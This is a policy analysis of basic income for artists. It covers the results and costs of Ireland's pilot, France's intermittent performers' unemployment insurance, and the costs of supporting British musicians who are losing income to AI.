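| Hours a week on creative practice | Almost 8 more |
| Hours a week working outside the arts | 2.7 fewer |
| Able to live from arts work alone | 9 percentage points more likely |
| Spending on their practice | €550 a month more |
| Difficulty making ends meet | 19 points less likely |
| Unable to afford at least two of 11 basic items | 20 points less likely |
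| Depressed or downhearted in the past four weeks | 6 points less likely |
| Anxious in the past four weeks | 8 points less likely |

More than a third of recipients said they could live from arts work alone, compared with less than a quarter of the control group. The question was unclear about whether to count the payment itself, so the real effect on earning power may be smaller.

After two years, recipients of Ireland's basic income for artists spent 11 more hours a week on their practice than the control group, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts*. Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* (2025) reports that they also worked 3.5 fewer hours outside the arts. The payment didn't change how much unpaid work they did or what they charged for commissions, so they didn't seem to undercut other artists.

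All the answers in the experiment are self-reported, and artists who wanted the scheme to continue had a reason to sound enthusiastic. Among those first chosen, 408 people declined a place in the control group and only 27 declined the payment, so the groups weren't perfectly comparable. But very few people dropped out later, and the effects on working hours are large.

The Basic Income for the Arts pilot cost about €35 million a year, or €21 million to €22 million once extra tax revenue and lower welfare spending are counted. The Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* estimates in a cost-benefit analysis that society gained €1.39 for every euro of net cost. Recipients earned over €500 a month more from the arts and about €280 less from other work.

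But almost €80 million of the roughly €100 million in benefits is the value the analysts assigned to better psychological well-being. Without it, the return is about 28 cents per euro. That benefit is real, but a cleaner or a bus driver would probably also feel better with €325 more a week, so it isn't a reason to choose artists over other workers.

### The scheme that followed

The Irish government announced in October 2025 that it would make the programme permanent, but each artist will receive payments only temporarily. The programme will pay 2,000 randomly selected artists €325 a week for three years, then replace them with another 2,000. Casey (2026), in *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*, reports a budget of €34.4 million for a full year.

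Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts has started slowly. *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’* (Loughlin, 2026) reports that 780 artists heard in mid-October that they were eligible, and another 450 in November. By early December the government had selected 1,247 of more than 10,000 applicants, according to *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026). It won't select the remaining recipients until it has decided all the appeals, and *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports complaints that the process lacks transparency. Baker adds that artists find the entry conditions stricter than in the pilot.

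In a letter to The Irish Times, reposted by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2025), Irish campaigners for basic income called on the government to keep paying the first 2,000 recipients and extend the payment to all arts workers throughout their careers. Paying 10,000 people would cost €169 million a year before tax.

### France's insurance for intermittent performers

France supports performers through unemployment insurance, but only those who already get a fair amount of paid work qualify. According to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires sociales* (Maillot, 2026), people who work on successive short contracts in film, broadcasting and live performance need 507 hours of paid work in 12 months, compared with 910 hours over a longer period under the ordinary rules. A single concert counts as 12 hours, so 43 concerts are enough. The insurance pays a daily benefit for days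 without work for up to a year, and performers who reach 507 hours again can renew it.

The insurance covered 138,000 people at the end of 2024, including technicians, according to *Allocataires après un CDD d'intermittent du spectacle* (2026) by Unédic, which manages the insurance. Unédic says 23% of them, or about 32,000 people, worked in music and singing. In an average month, 89% of everyone covered received a payment, which averaged €1,150 after deductions. On these figures, the benefits cost about €1.7 billion a year, of which musicians receive about €390 million. The cost was €1.37 billion in 2018, according to France Travail, the public employment service. Abolishing the special rules would save much less than the full cost, since many performers would qualify for ordinary benefits.

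Most intermittent entertainment workers in France don't qualify for the unemployment benefits meant for them. France Travail counted 305,000 intermittent workers in 2024, a third of whom had only one or two contracts all year.

The main dispute is over who should pay. In 2002 the scheme paid out €952 million and collected only €124 million in contributions, so workers and employers in other industries covered most of the cost. When employers and three unions tightened the rules in 2003, about 30% of intermittent workers lost their cover. Protests forced many festivals to cancel, including Avignon. The state created a fund for workers who had lost their cover, and a 2015 law guaranteed that performers would keep special rules. The full 12-month period returned in 2016.

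The argument came back in early 2026, when employers wanted to require 50 more hours, according to SUD Culture's *Intermittence pour toustes* (2026). The union wanted to lower the requirement to 419 hours, which it says is the average that intermittent workers work. Talks ended in February without cuts for performers, and the CGT called this a victory for its members in *Assurance chômage* (2026). The dispute could easily return, since Unédic's June forecast, *Situation financière de l'Assurance chômage à horizon 2028* (2026), puts the 2026 deficit of unemployment insurance as a whole at €2.3 billion.

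The French system protects musicians well against gaps between jobs but offers little protection against AI. A guitarist with 520 hours of work who loses two eight-hour studio days to an AI generator drops to 504 hours and may lose benefits worth €13,800 a year. AI most threatens composers who live on commissions and royalties, but the insurance doesn't cover that income because they aren't employees.

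### Whether musicians deserve special support

The economic argument for public money is that music benefits people who don't pay for it. A small band may develop a style that other musicians adopt, or train a player whom an orchestra hires ten years later. Neither the band's audience nor the orchestra pays for these benefits, so the market produces too few of them.

Britain has supported musicians in this way without intending to. *#WeAreViable, aren't we?* (Musgrave, 2025) describes how unemployment benefit and art school grants gave musicians time to practise in the 1960s and 1970s. From 1983 to 1991, the Enterprise Allowance Scheme paid unemployed people £40 a week to start a business. Jarvis Cocker of Pulp and members of Portishead used it, as did the founders of the record labels Warp and Creation. These examples suggest that the payments helped, but we remember the claimants who became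 famous, and some of them might have succeeded anyway.

The Irish analysis estimated that audiences gained €16.9 million in value over three years, less than a quarter of the net cost. The estimate leaves out any later influence on other artists, which would take decades to appear. Still, the benefits to the public measured so far don't cover the cost.

Illustrators and translators are also losing work to AI, and many of them need the money as much as musicians do. In *What happens when you give artists free money?*, Sanders and Piggott (2026) praise the Irish trial but point out that it pays people for their choice of career, not because they are poor. They also expect that a larger scheme could attract more people into the arts. In music, these newcomers would compete with existing musicians for the same wedding bookings and pupils.

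If the aim is to compensate people for lost work, helping everyone who loses work to AI is fairer than helping only musicians. Special support for musicians makes more sense as a way to train future ones. AI may take the small adverts and library tracks on which film composers learn their trade. A few years of income would give beginners time to learn in other ways, but it would not provide the credits and contacts that come with paid jobs.

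Musgrave concludes that a basic income for the arts isn't politically feasible in Britain. *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help*, from King's College London, says Ireland managed it because the public supported it. It traces that support to the pandemic, when people missed the arts and many received public money themselves.

### What it would cost to support 10,000 British musicians

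Suppose Britain wanted to bring 10,000 full-time musicians up to the median wage of about £34,000. The cost depends on how much they already earn:

| Scheme | Yearly payment to each | What she must earn herself | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full salary | £34,000 | Nothing | £340 million |
| Irish-style payment of £280 a week | £14,560 | £19,440 | £146 million |
| Top-up for musicians who earn £25,000 | £9,000 | £25,000 | £90 million |

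The Irish-style payment would cost about £5 per British household. If the government recovered 40% through tax and lower benefits, as Ireland did, the net cost would be about £88 million. The top-up is cheaper, but if it shrinks by £1 for every extra pound a musician earns, she has no financial reason to take another booking.

Enabling 10,000 more musicians to live from music would cost far more than supporting 10,000 musicians, because many recipients would have lived from music anyway and many others still couldn't. In Ireland, about nine more recipients in every 100 said they could live from the arts. If payments had the same effect in Britain, it would have to pay about 111,000 people, costing £1.6 billion a year, or roughly £1 billion net. Britain could reduce this by choosing musicians who are close to earning a living, but it would have to identify them, and Ireland's appeals show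 how much resentment even simple eligibility checks can cause.

If the hypothetical British musician lost all her royalties and commissions to AI, she would have £15,000 a year left from concerts and teaching after costs. An Irish-style payment would raise that to £29,560, more than the £27,000 the office job pays, so she could stay in music. The payment would stop after three years, and her income would fall back to £15,000 unless she had found new work.
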